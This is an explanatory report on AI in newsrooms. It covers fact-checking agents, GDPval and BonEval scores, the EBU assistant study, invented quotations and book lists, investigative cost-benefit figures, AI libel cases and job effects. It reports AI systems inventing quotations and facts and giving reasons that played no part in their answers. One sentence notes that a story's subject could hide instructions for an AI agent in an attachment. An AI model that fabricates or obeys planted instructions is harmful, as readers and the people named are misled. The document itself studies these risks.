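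A checker is much more useful if it consults a source that the writer did not. The agents that caught false citations succeeded because they opened the court rulings, whose contents don't depend on what a model believes. Likewise, a checker that has to find the original minutes and compare the vote count adds a good deal, while one that only judges whether a draft sounds right adds almost nothing. Even a checker that looks for original records can't confirm the clerk's email if the only other copy is in the colleague's inbox.

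Automated checkers also block true claims. On the AVeriTeC dataset, Pavlíček and colleagues' automatic rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65 per cent, because they overturned more right answers than wrong ones. Nobody outside Redazione Zero will know when its AI verifiers stop a true story, so readers can't complain about it as they can about a false story that is published.

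## Writing and summarising

Once she has checked the parks story, the reporter has the tender, the scoring sheets, the leaked email, the minutes and notes from several interviews. A language model can turn these into seven hundred readable words in under a minute. Suppose her notes on the winning firm's director contain only the words "hung up". The model may write that he "declined to comment", because that phrase is so common in news stories about people in trouble. In fact he had told her that a friend mentioned the tender to him, so the stock phrase would be a false claim about the call.

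AI is now very good at writing from material that somebody has gathered. It is much less reliable when the material has a gap, because a model tends to fill it with what such stories usually contain. The Associated Press's templates could not invent details this way because they could only use the numbers in their feed. A language model writes invented sentences as fluently as supported ones. Much of the disagreement about whether AI can write news comes from tests that supply different amounts of the material a story needs.

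### Work tasks with the files attached

The best evidence on writing comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), for which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into test tasks. The test covers 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers, including "News analysts, reporters, and journalists" and "Editors". Each task consists of a request like one an employer might make and the finished work that the professional produced. About two-thirds of the tasks come with reference files.

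A model gets the same request and files as a human professional. Another professional from the same occupation then compares the two pieces of work, without labels, and judges which is better or whether they are equally good. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Even so, style sometimes revealed which piece was the model's, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two professionals who graded the same piece agreed about 71 per cent of the time, so the results are a fair guide to professional opinion, though that opinion is divided.

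In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* put the top model at about 74 per cent. By April 2026 the figure was 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but its announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the same 220 public tasks but ranks models against one another rather than against people (*Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks*, 2026).

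The rates behind these averages vary widely by job. In 2025 Claude's rate ranged from 81 per cent for counter and rental clerks to 2 per cent for audio and video technicians, with film and video editors at 17 per cent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude already matched or outpaced text editors. Patwardhan and colleagues chart the rates for reporters and editors but do not give the percentages in their text. Those percentages would be only a rough guide, because the graded set has just five tasks for each occupation.

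The overall score may also not measure writing. On plain-text tasks, GPT-5 won only 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 14 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). On PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, Claude won between 45 and 48 per cent. Part of its lead came from attractive layout, which does little for a reporter whose website lays out the page. But Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, and a news story submitted as a Word file would probably not have counted as plain text. Newer models may well have closed this gap, but the overall scores don't show whether they have.

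A win rate also treats all losses alike. GPT-5 lost about 61 per cent of its comparisons. When other professionals examined a set of those losses, they most often called the work acceptable but weaker, and in 23 per cent of cases they preferred it to the human's. They rated about 29 per cent bad or worse, including about 3 per cent that they called catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Roughly one in fifty of all GPT-5's pieces was therefore catastrophic. At that rate, a newspaper that published twenty pieces a day without checking them would print a catastrophic one about every third day. Today's models lose far less often, so the rate has surely fallen, but one libel can cost a small newspaper more than it saves on hundreds of routine stories.

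### What comes before the draft

GDPval's tasks supply the information a reporter would otherwise have to gather. A GDPval version of the parks story would give the model the clerk's email in a folder. Patwardhan and colleagues say they excluded work that requires communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or access to personal information. Those categories cover most of what the reporter did before she started writing.

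GDPval also reports a test with requests cut to 42 per cent of their original length, without hints about where to find particular data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. An editor's instruction to a reporter is often shorter still ("see if there's anything in this parks contract"), and the reporter may spend two days finding out what the story is before starting the kind of task that GDPval measures.

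Reviewing a draft takes time too. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time for a professional who asks a model once, checks the result, and does the job personally if the result is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do it unaided

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to complete one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The first two rows below follow from the paper's figures. The third is a rough projection that combines GPT-5.5's later win rate with GPT-5's drafting time and the same review time.

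| Model | Wins or ties | Drafting and review | Redoing rejected work | Total, against 404 minutes unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 110 minutes | 354 minutes | 464 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 114 minutes | 246 minutes | 360 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (projected) | 84.9% | 114 minutes | 61 minutes | 175 minutes |

Using GPT-4o would have slowed the professional down. GPT-5 saved a little time, although it drafted about ninety times as fast as a person. At GPT-5.5's win rate, the professional saves more than half the time, and review takes up over 60 per cent of what remains. A better model could save at most another 61 minutes, unless the professional also reviewed less carefully.

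How long a review takes depends a great deal on who does it. The reporter on the parks story could check a draft quickly because she would know that the director had not declined to comment. An editor who had never seen her notes would have to read them all, or trust the draft. In an AI-native newsroom nobody has made the calls or read the documents, so a careful reviewer has to start almost from the beginning.

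### A benchmark made from newspapers

Newsroom writing includes many tasks smaller than a whole article. *Reading the News* (Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2026) introduces BonEval, a benchmark built from articles by the Swedish publisher Bonnier News. (Borggren works at both Bonnier News and Linköping University.) Models must write a headline for an article, write the opening paragraph from the rest of the text, and summarise an article in bullet points. They must also sort articles by topic, identify the people, organisations and places central to them, and answer general-knowledge quizzes.

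The three writing tasks involve only composing, because the model is given the full article. Borggren and colleagues scored the models' texts from 0 to 100 by how many strings of characters and words they shared with the journalist's published version. The best small model scored about 30 on headlines, 35 on opening paragraphs and 50 on summaries.

These low figures don't mean that 30 per cent of the headlines were good. Two competent editors would write different headlines for the parks story ("Parks contract went to official's brother" and "Council asked to explain $1.2 million deal"), and each would score poorly when measured against the other. A headline that reused the right words to state something false could score higher than either. The scores are useful for comparing models, but a publisher that wanted to know whether the headlines were good would have to ask editors, as OpenAI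 did.

Borggren and colleagues mainly tested whether a publisher could improve a small model by training it further on its own archive of 14.6 million articles. The model has eight billion parameters, which is small enough for a publisher to run without sending anything to an AI company. The extra training raised scores from 32 to 35 on opening paragraphs and from 46 to 50 on summaries, compared with the developer's own instruction-following version, but hardly changed headline scores. In trials on a smaller model, training on news articles alone made it worse overall. It improved only when the researchers mixed in other material, and the best mixture combined news with computer code, English text and general Swedish text.

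The largest gain was in knowledge. On a set of questions about Sweden, where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score, further training raised the model from 21 to 42. But a model that still scores only 42 after training on millions of Swedish news articles should not be supplying facts about Sweden from memory. A newsroom would do much better to retrieve material from its archive and have the model compose from that. Larger models know far more, but they too will be least reliable on small local facts that appear in only a handful of articles.

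### Drafting in working newsrooms

Some journalists already work this way every day. Nick Lichtenberg of the business magazine Fortune has produced more than 600 stories with AI's help, Pachal reports. At Platformer, a technology newsletter, Ella Markianos trained an AI clone on the archive to write in the voice of her editor, Casey Newton. Pachal's own outlet, The Media Copilot, has for months been publishing articles that AI drafts and people edit.

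Lichtenberg's total shows that one journalist using AI can publish a lot of stories, but "with AI's help" could mean anything from tidying his paragraphs to drafting whole articles that he then approves. The first would be assisted automation and the second reviewed automation, and the risk of error differs a good deal between them. Pachal doesn't give the number of corrections, which would be more informative than the number of stories.

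Pachal's test of an AI freelancer is smaller but easier to interpret. An agent called Ash applied for a writing job, disclosed that it was an AI and offered to write a sample. Pachal asked for 500 words on how newsrooms can use Zapier, a service that connects programs so that an event in one triggers an action in another. Ash delivered the draft within a day. Pachal said that if an inexperienced human freelancer had submitted it, he would have called it potentially publishable after edits for house style, a full fact-check and the removal of a few giveaway signs of AI.

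One draft is not much evidence, but the verdict fits the GDPval results. The subject suited the agent, because Zapier's features are thoroughly documented on the web and the guide needed no interviews. Even so, Pachal wanted a full fact-check, not just a check of the doubtful passages. Fluent prose gives an editor few clues about which sentence is wrong. A reporter who is unsure of a date will often write around it, which an experienced editor learns to spot, but a model's sentence about a feature Zapier doesn't have would probably read like the accurate sentences around it.

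Pachal also doubts that such drafts are worth buying, since most journalists who have spent time with these tools could produce the same thing themselves. He is probably right about routine explanatory writing, where the price of a draft based on well-known facts is falling towards the cost of checking it.

### Assistants that have to find the news

A chatbot that answers a question about today's news has to search for reports, choose among them, notice which are out of date and credit the right ones, as well as write the answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a test of how well chatbots do this, which the BBC led. For the resulting report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged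 whether each answer was accurate, credited its sources properly, kept opinion apart from fact and gave enough context.

The union announced in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Thirty-one per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading credits, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. An answer could have more than one of these problems.

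Gemini accounts for a good part of the total. It had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three must have averaged about 35 per cent, so a person who used one of them in 2025 had roughly a one in three chance of getting a significantly flawed answer. That rate is still bad, but it is lower than the headline figure.

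The EBU's journalists marked AI answers against a standard and, unlike GDPval, did not compare them with professionals' work. If they had marked 3,000 ordinary news items for missing context and blurred attribution, they would have found some significant problems there too, but nobody knows how many. That doesn't make invented details acceptable, but the journalists who decided what counted as a "significant issue" had a stake in the result. They worked for organisations that produce the news the assistants were summarising, and the EBU used the results to press regulators to act.

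The EBU's announcement names the products but not the model versions. It appeared in October 2025, so those versions are all more than a year old, and today's assistants search and cite far better. The EBU did find some improvement on the BBC's test from earlier that year, in which more than half of the answers had significant problems. It said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, and it should, because people will keep citing the 45 per cent figure long after the products it describes have gone.

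The EBU study, which critics of AI in newsrooms often cite, tested consumer products answering the public's questions, not tools that draft from a reporter's notes. A reporter who supplies the notes has already done the searching and knows who said what, which removes the main cause of the sourcing problems in the study. The study applies directly when she asks a chatbot for a paragraph of background on, for example, the council's earlier contracts, because she is then using it as the EBU's journalists did and pasting the result into a news story.

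### Quotations that nobody said

The most damaging inventions are false quotations attributed to real people. News stories usually contain quotations, so a model that writes a story without being given any will tend to make up something the person might plausibly have said. A model summarising a report can make a subtler error by paraphrasing a sentence and putting quotation marks around the paraphrase.

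Experienced journalists can miss quotations invented by AI tools. In March 2026 Mediahuis, which publishes newspapers in Belgium, the Netherlands and Ireland, suspended a senior journalist over quotations in his newsletter that the people named had never said. He had used AI tools to summarise reports and trusted the summaries, and he apologised. The reports were real, so he would have caught every invented quotation by searching for it in the original.

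A freelancer can also invent the reporting. In *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, Nuñez (2026) interviewed Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local, an online magazine in Toronto. A freelance writer's pitch made him suspicious, and he found fake stories in major newsrooms among the writer's earlier work. People quoted in those articles told him they had never spoken to the writer. The editors who accepted the stories had received clean drafts on sensible subjects with believable experts and had no particular reason to doubt them, so they were not careless by the standards of the trade.

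Editors have always trusted that the reporting took place. They correct the structure, cut the dull parts, question claims that sound wrong and watch for libel, but they rarely ask for proof of an interview. Journalists fabricated stories long before AI. In the 1990s Stephen Glass of The New Republic invented people and companies, and had to forge notes and build a fake company website to get past the magazine's fact-checkers. The effort put most people off, and weak writers who tried it often gave themselves away in their prose. A model now removes both obstacles, because it can invent experts, quotations and interview notes in a few minutes.

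AI-written text is sometimes published without editing. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement that recommended fifteen books, ten of which did not exist, although the authors named were mostly real and famous. The freelancer who had compiled the list with AI for a syndication company apologised and admitted that he had not checked it. Anyone at the company or either newspaper could have caught the mistake by looking up the titles, but each seems to have assumed that somebody else had.

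Part of this checking is easy to automate. A program can search the reporter's transcripts and documents for the exact words of every quotation in a draft and flag any it can't find. This needs no judgement, and ordinary text search would do most of it. Such a check would have caught the quotations at Mediahuis. A newsroom that uses AI on its drafts without running one is taking an unnecessary risk.

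The same program would not have caught the writer who pitched The Local, because a person who invents an interview can also invent its transcript. The editor has to contact the people quoted, using details from a university directory or company switchboard rather than from the freelancer, who may have invented the people too. Ringing two people takes perhaps twenty minutes, which is practical for a new contributor's first few articles but not for an outlet that publishes a hundred AI-drafted items a day. An AI agent could send emails instead, and it might get more replies than agents looking for interviews do, because people care about the quotes a newspaper is about to attribute to them.

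## Accountability reporting

Accountability reporting exposes wrongdoing or failure by powerful people and institutions. It uses all six functions described so far, and it also requires an outlet to decide that somebody did wrong, publish that under its own name, and keep asking what the authorities intend to do about it. A false accusation of corruption can end a career, and a true one will usually meet denials, lawyers' letters and pressure on the people who helped with the story.

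### Showing that somebody did wrong

In the 1980s, the American journalism scholars James Ettema and Theodore Glasser began studying how investigative reporters come to believe their own stories. Daily reporters can mostly avoid the question. A reporter who writes that police arrested a man for burglary doesn't have to prove the burglary. She only has to quote the police correctly, because they are the authority for the claim. An investigative reporter is often accusing the authority itself, so nobody has vouched for the claim in advance and she has to build the case herself. Their paper *On the Epistemology of Investigative Journalism* (1985) describes how she screens the tip, weighs each piece of evidence, fits the pieces into one account, and then asks whether another account would fit them as well.

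Ettema and Glasser's *Custodians of Conscience* (1998) deals with the moral part of the work. The reporters they interviewed tended to insist that they made no moral judgements and only reported facts. Ettema and Glasser thought this was half true. The reporters looked for a standard that somebody else had set, then showed that the conduct fell short of it. A law or an agency's own rules served best. Where there was no rule, reporters turned to experts or to a sense of decency they expected readers to share.

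In the parks case, suppose the council's code of conduct requires officials to declare contracts involving close relatives, and the minutes contain no declaration. A language model given both documents could easily find the breach. If the code instead covers spouses and children but not brothers, the deputy head broke no rule on declarations, and the story may be that the rule is too weak. Whether that is a scandal depends on what townspeople expect of their officials. A model can argue either side in seconds, but the newspaper has to pick one, and the official will want to know who decided that he had done wrong.

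### What an investigation costs and who benefits

Investigations are expensive, and most of the benefit goes to people who never paid for them. The Stanford professor James Hamilton tried to measure the costs and benefits in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). One of his cases, a 2008 series in the Raleigh News & Observer, found that 580 people on probation in North Carolina had been convicted of killing someone between 2000 and 2008. As Hamilton explained in CJR, the ten articles took six months and cost $216,500. The state changed its probation staff, laws, policies and spending. He estimated that each dollar the paper spent produced $287 in net benefits in the first full year of the reforms, or about $62 million in all. Only 6 per cent of the state's households paid for the printed paper.

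Hamilton estimated the value of a Washington Post series on shootings by the city's police, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 1999. He credited the resulting reforms with saving eight lives. The US government valued a life at $9 million when it weighed the costs and benefits of regulations, so the benefit came to $72 million. According to ProMarket, the series cost about $400,000, so each dollar spent produced about $180 in benefits.

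Both figures are valid only if the reforms would not have happened without the articles. Hamilton also chose investigations that had visibly changed something, and many change nothing. But if one investigation in twenty matched the probation series and the other nineteen achieved nothing, the average return would still be about $14 per dollar. The newspaper can't collect that money from the people whose lives it saved, which is why Hamilton calls such reporting "underprovided in the market" (quoted in Poynter, 2016).

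AI lowers only part of the cost. If reading records took half of the six months spent on the probation series and AI had cut that half by nine-tenths, the series would still have cost about $119,000. *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation's review of 44 studies, calls this a "cost disease". Advertising and public relations can automate much more of their work than investigative reporters can, so they can offer the same people better pay.

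### From tip to follow-up

| Stage | What the parks reporter does | What AI can now contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | Takes a losing bidder's call | Flags oddities in published records |
| Records request | Asks for the tender and scoring sheets | Drafts the request and tracks the deadline |
| Documents | Compares the firm's age with the date of the advertisement | Searches, extracts, translates and compares in bulk |
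| Human sources | Gets the email from the clerk | Transcribes, suggests questions |
| Legal review | Defends each sentence to a lawyer | Links each sentence to its evidence |
| Right of reply | Puts each allegation to the deputy head | Lists the allegations and can send them |
| Publication | Publishes under the paper's name | Drafts, checks quotations against transcripts |
| Follow-up | Goes back to the council | Watches agendas and court lists for years |

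Some of the best tips come from noticing that information is missing. According to an article by Hamilton in Nieman Reports, the Post's police investigation began when a database specialist noticed that an FBI report on homicides had no figures for justifiable killings by police. A model could spot that omission if someone asked it what the report should contain, but a system that only ranks items in its feed would miss it because the missing figures would never appear there.

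Reporters often have to work hard to obtain records before software can read them. GIJN points out that they may have to negotiate for or buy even "public" data, sometimes one record at a time. An AI agent can write a good records request, but a person or company has to make it. British law, for instance, requires the applicant's name. It also lets agencies refuse vexatious requests, so an outlet whose agents sent thousands might soon get fewer answers than a reporter who sent five. Suppliers can also withdraw evidence. During the war with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs restricted access to its images at the US government's request, and CNTI notes that this sharply reduced what journalists could document independently.

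CNTI's review finds the clearest gains in work with documents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution used machine learning to narrow over 100,000 documents from regulators to roughly 6,000 that probably concerned doctors' sexual misconduct. Researchers working with the Dutch magazine De Groene Amsterdammer set up fake TikTok accounts and had a model that understands images behave like a user. The app inferred the accounts' interests within seconds and began promoting content about eating disorders within minutes. The review quotes a judgement that AI systems "can neither produce nor verify" new information that isn't yet in digital form. That is right about a clerk's email that she hasn't shown to anyone, but in the TikTok experiment software did produce new evidence.

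Most of the 44 studies rely on interviews, prototypes and small collaborations, largely in the United States and Europe, so the review is better evidence of what investigative teams say than of how well the tools work. The review found that tools built for one investigation often can't be reused in the next, because each investigation is different. Some teams choose simpler algorithms over more powerful ones because a reporter can inspect each decision, and some newsrooms abandoned a tool that was good at finding anomalies because they couldn't rely on it. Small newsrooms are the least able to pay for these tools.

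At legal review, a lawyer asks how the reporter knows each fact in the draft, whether she could prove it in court, and who else the words might describe. AI can help the reporter prepare by attaching the supporting page to every sentence. The lawyer will also ask whether a source would testify if the subject of the story sued, which depends on what the reporter has promised the source.

Giving the subject of a story a chance to reply can change the story shortly before publication. Suppose a reporter has an email in which a deputy head asks a colleague to have bids scored again, and his brother's firm won the contract. He replies that he asked because someone had typed one firm's price wrongly. The reporter then has to check the price sheets, which software could compare in a minute, and go back to the colleague. If the deputy head is telling the truth, the email no longer suggests that the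 bidding was fixed, but his brother's firm still won and he still didn't declare the relationship. An editor has to decide whether that is worth publishing. A subject who knows that an AI agent will read his reply can also hide instructions for it in an attachment.

AI may add the most in follow-up, by doing work that newsrooms now skip. The benefits in Hamilton's calculations came from reforms, and a council can promise a reform and drop it a year later, when the reporter is on another story. An AI agent can check every agenda until the council keeps or breaks its promise. The Colombian outlet Cuestión Pública has a related tool, Odin, which searches its past investigations when someone in them returns to the news and drafts background for editors. CNTI reports that Odin cut this work from hours to minutes.

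### What people did with the Epstein files

The Epstein files were close to ideal material for AI, and the Epstein Files Engine helped The New York Times with some of its articles. The five editors who spoke to the Reuters Institute in the first three weeks described AI as a way to search, label and group pages, and none credited it with finding a particular story.

Journalists described a great deal of human work in covering the Epstein documents. Before the release, the Guardian's reporters met several times and wrote a strategy document about what they expected to find. Each had assigned targets, including the names and addresses of properties. The BBC divided the search by beat, so its royal reporters looked for the former Prince Andrew and its business reporters looked at transactions. The Miami Herald relied on Julie K. Brown, who had reported on Epstein for years, to tell colleagues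 which angles mattered. When an email mentioned a meeting, reporters looked for flight logs or other records showing that it had taken place. Editors also had to deal with forged documents circulating online, some made with AI.

The most serious consequence in those weeks began with the listener who found the former Prince Andrew's email to Epstein and sent it to the BBC, which reported it. On 19 February, police arrested Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, as he is now called, on suspicion of misconduct in public office. An arrest is not a charge or a conviction. But the listener would probably not have had the same effect without a broadcaster that checked the email and put its name to the report.

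The release came about partly because of earlier reporting that AI could not have done. For a 2018 series, Brown identified about 80 women who said Epstein had abused them, and persuaded a few to describe it on the record. Federal prosecutors charged Epstein the next year, and the prosecutor in charge acknowledged the help of investigative journalism. Without those interviews, Congress might never have had a reason to order the release of three million pages.

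### AI in prize-winning investigations

The Pulitzer Prizes have required entrants to disclose their use of AI since 2024. Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI* reports that five of that year's 45 finalists disclosed using it, and two of them won. The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI* reports that eight finalists disclosed using it in 2026, and five of them won.

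The Associated Press used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology, and The Wall Street Journal used one to summarise thousands of public documents on floods in Texas. The Minnesota Star Tribune used ChatGPT to translate a diary that a female shooter had written in imitation Cyrillic, then asked language experts to check the translation. At The New York Times, reporters first classified the US financial regulator's cryptocurrency cases by hand, then used GPT-5 to check their work. This is a cautious way to use a model because a reporter can review a disagreement in a few minutes, and the model's errors can't change the classification on their own.

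None of these four uses involved talking to anyone or writing the story. The Pulitzers are a biased sample of AI's use in writing, because their administrator, Marjorie Miller, has said AI might not be appropriate for writing or editing work meant for a prize. Journalists who draft with AI therefore have good reason to enter other work.

### Who pays for a false accusation

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations. In the United States, a private person generally has to show that the publisher was at least careless. A public official or public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or published it with reckless disregard for the truth.

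When a newspaper prints a libel that a chatbot wrote, the newspaper is easier to sue successfully than the AI company. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the odds of beating the AI company "slim". It relies on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT wrongly said the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement, according to the law firm Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. She also rejected the argument that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes is careless in itself. She said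 this would make the company liable no matter how much care it took, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025).

Other courts have been less protective of AI companies. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a suit against Google over its Bard chatbot, which allegedly accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge applied ordinary defamation precedents at this early stage and left the new questions for later. A German court has held Google liable for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results, and Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). A newspaper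 is still to blame for the errors it publishes, because it presents its articles as fact, and its reporter may be sued too. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* gives a hypothetical example in which a reporter's AI tool confuses a college footballer with a namesake who had been arrested, and the player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI platform.

A public official might find it harder to win a defamation suit against an outlet that publishes AI stories without a human reading them than against one that checks them badly. American courts have held that recklessness means the publisher actually had serious doubts about the story, and an owner who never read it had none. But courts have also held that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as malice, and a judge could easily see a decision never to read the stories that way. If a checking agent had marked the disputed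 sentence as doubtful and the software published it anyway, the log would be strong evidence for the person suing.

A site called BNN Breaking published an AI-written article about a well-known Irish broadcaster facing trial for alleged sexual misconduct and illustrated it with a photograph of Dave Fanning, who had nothing to do with the case. Microsoft's MSN portal showed the article to readers in Ireland for hours. MediaPost's *AI Garages* reports that Fanning sued and that BNN Breaking has since gone offline, leaving Microsoft, which only distributed the article, to face the lawsuit.

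By contrast, an established publisher can't disappear. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player, because The New York Times had wrongly placed him at the scene of a fatal shooting, according to The Game Nashville's *Jury rules N.Y. Times defamed Bama hoops player* (2026). Journalists, not AI, made the error. The award would pay for more than 40 investigations like the probation series, so a publisher that automates accusations takes a large risk to save a fairly small amount of money.

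### Insurance

News organisations usually insure against libel, and insurers are divided about AI. Many policies for other businesses now contain AI exclusions. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* describes optional clauses that an industry body issued for general business policies. One removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI, and that category normally includes libel. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion in several kinds of professional policy. It defines AI so broadly that it could apply to software that companies have used for years. Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent policyholders, argues that courts read exclusions narrowly and will not let them cancel the cover a customer paid for. That may well be right, but a small publisher would have to pay to argue it in court.

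A policy that covers libel but doesn't mention AI may still leave publishers unsure whether AI-written content is covered. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) warns that the media cover in standard cyber policies assumes a human author and a traditional review. Publishers can now buy clearer terms. Since 30 July 2026, a media policy from the specialist insurer CFC (2026) has stated that it can cover defamation claims where AI "has contributed to content creation". The announcement doesn't address outlets where AI creates everything and nobody reads it before publication, so the owner of such an outlet should ask the insurer before relying on the policy.

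### Corrections and replies

People named in a false story often want a correction more than a lawsuit, and their rights depend on where they live. France and Germany give people named in the press a legal right to have a reply published. The US Supreme Court struck down a similar Florida law in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) because it forced a newspaper to print material against its will. American states encourage corrections indirectly. Florida, for example, requires people to notify a publisher at least five days before suing for libel, and a prompt correction can spare the publisher punitive damages. In Britain, the code that most large newspapers follow requires them to correct significant inaccuracies promptly.

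These rules also apply to AI-written stories, but a person has to be there to receive complaints. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* describes a company, run by three Australian brothers, that bought dozens of real publications and filled them with articles under more than 50 invented authors. After Futurism asked for comment, the company deleted dozens of the profiles and articles and admitted that the authors weren't real people. It then kept publishing, partly under an "editorial team" byline. Unlike a correction, deleting an article doesn't tell people who read it that it was wrong.

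### Does an accusation need a human author?

The case for a human author is that somebody must be able to defend the story. An essay in Common Dreams argues that news outlets have to be able to explain why they ran a story, whom they spoke to and what they left out, and that readers assume a journalist can do this. AJ writes in *AI can't be wrong the way a reporter can...and that's the problem* that when someone calls to complain, people in the newsroom check the notes, replay the recording and try to remember what the source actually said.

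An AI system could do some of this better than a reporter. It can keep every search, page and draft, while a reporter may lose notes. But that record is different from the system's explanation of why it did what it did. Models readily give reasons that played no part in their answers, as the Georgia Tech researchers found when models explained where photographs came from. Starbuck's lawsuit depends partly on this distinction. He alleges that Google deliberately biased Bard against him, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge refused to dismiss the theory before seeing evidence, and *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses it as a possible way to prove actual malice. The chatbot's statement is weak evidence of Google's intentions, and an AI reporter's defence of its own story would be equally weak.

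The opposing view is that the public needs only an identifiable publisher who pays for errors. Kai Spears won his award from a company, and the fact that a human had made the mistake did nothing to repair the damage. When the Chicago Sun-Times distributed an AI-generated list of books that mostly didn't exist, its chief executive, Melissa Bell, traced the error through the organisation, including her own decision not to give up the revenue. "At every step in the process, people made choices to allow this to happen," she wrote, as quoted in Loud Poet's *A modest defense of Marco Buscaglia* (2025). The freelancer who had used the AI lost the work, so he and Bell both answered for text that neither had written.

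Some legal systems distinguish the person legally responsible for an article from the person who writes it. French law requires every publication to name a director, whom prosecutors pursue first over an unlawful article, and German state laws require a named responsible editor. This arrangement suits AI-written news. It also avoids putting reporters' bylines on articles that AI mostly wrote, a practice that reporters at The Sacramento Bee objected to, according to Fast Company Middle East. A byline on work a reporter didn't do makes her answerable for facts she never checked.

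A solvent publisher with a named person in charge seems able to answer for errors, but that is not enough to produce accountability reporting, because a publisher can lose millions by printing a false accusation and loses nothing by dropping a true one. Redazione Zero, the automated Italian site, bans crime and court reporting for this reason, which is sensible for an owner who can't check the stories. In an ordinary newsroom, a reporter who has spent months on an investigation argues with the lawyer over each cut, finds another document, or threatens to take the story elsewhere. A publisher could instruct an AI agent to argue too, but could also instruct it to stop.

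### Questions from a machine

Nobody seems to have tested whether officials answer an AI agent's questions about their own conduct. Many might reply to a formal request, because the story could otherwise report that they did not respond, and voters will read that the same way whoever sent the request. An official's lawyer might even prefer an agent, since written questions allow a careful statement and an agent can't confront the official in person.

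The statement would contain only what the official wanted to admit. The director of the winning parks firm revealed that a friend had told him about the tender because he was talking to a reporter and answered before thinking it through. Embarrassment also helps reporters get answers in such conversations, and the Chinese debt-collection experiment suggests that people feel less of it with a machine. Officials are least able to ignore a machine when the law requires them to answer, as it does with records requests. When they answer only to avoid looking bad in front of someone, an outlet will probably do better to send a reporter to the council meeting.

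## How automation affects newsroom jobs

Whether a newspaper keeps its local reporters depends on its owner as well as on what AI can do. In September 2026 McClatchy, a chain of 30 American newspapers, laid off the reporters who covered city hall in Miami and Tacoma. Earlier that year it had introduced an AI tool that turns its reporters' articles into new ones. The tool can't cover a city hall, and the company gave a reason other than AI for the layoffs. AI can also reduce newsroom employment in ways other than replacing reporters outright.

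### Saving 30 per cent of a reporter's time

Suppose a local newsroom has ten reporters who each work 40 hours a week. AI transcribes, searches and drafts for them, and after they have checked its work it saves each of them 30 per cent of their time. The newsroom can now produce in 280 hours what used to take 400. The editor could cut three reporters and publish as much as before, or keep all ten and publish 43 per cent more, because each story takes 0.7 times as long and 1/0.7 is about 1.43. In general:

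posts needed = current posts × (1 − share of time saved) × (new amount of reporting / old amount)

| Reporting the newsroom wants | Posts needed |
|---|---|
| The same as before | 7 |
| 20% more | 8.4 |
| 43% more | 10 |
| 60% more | 11.2 |

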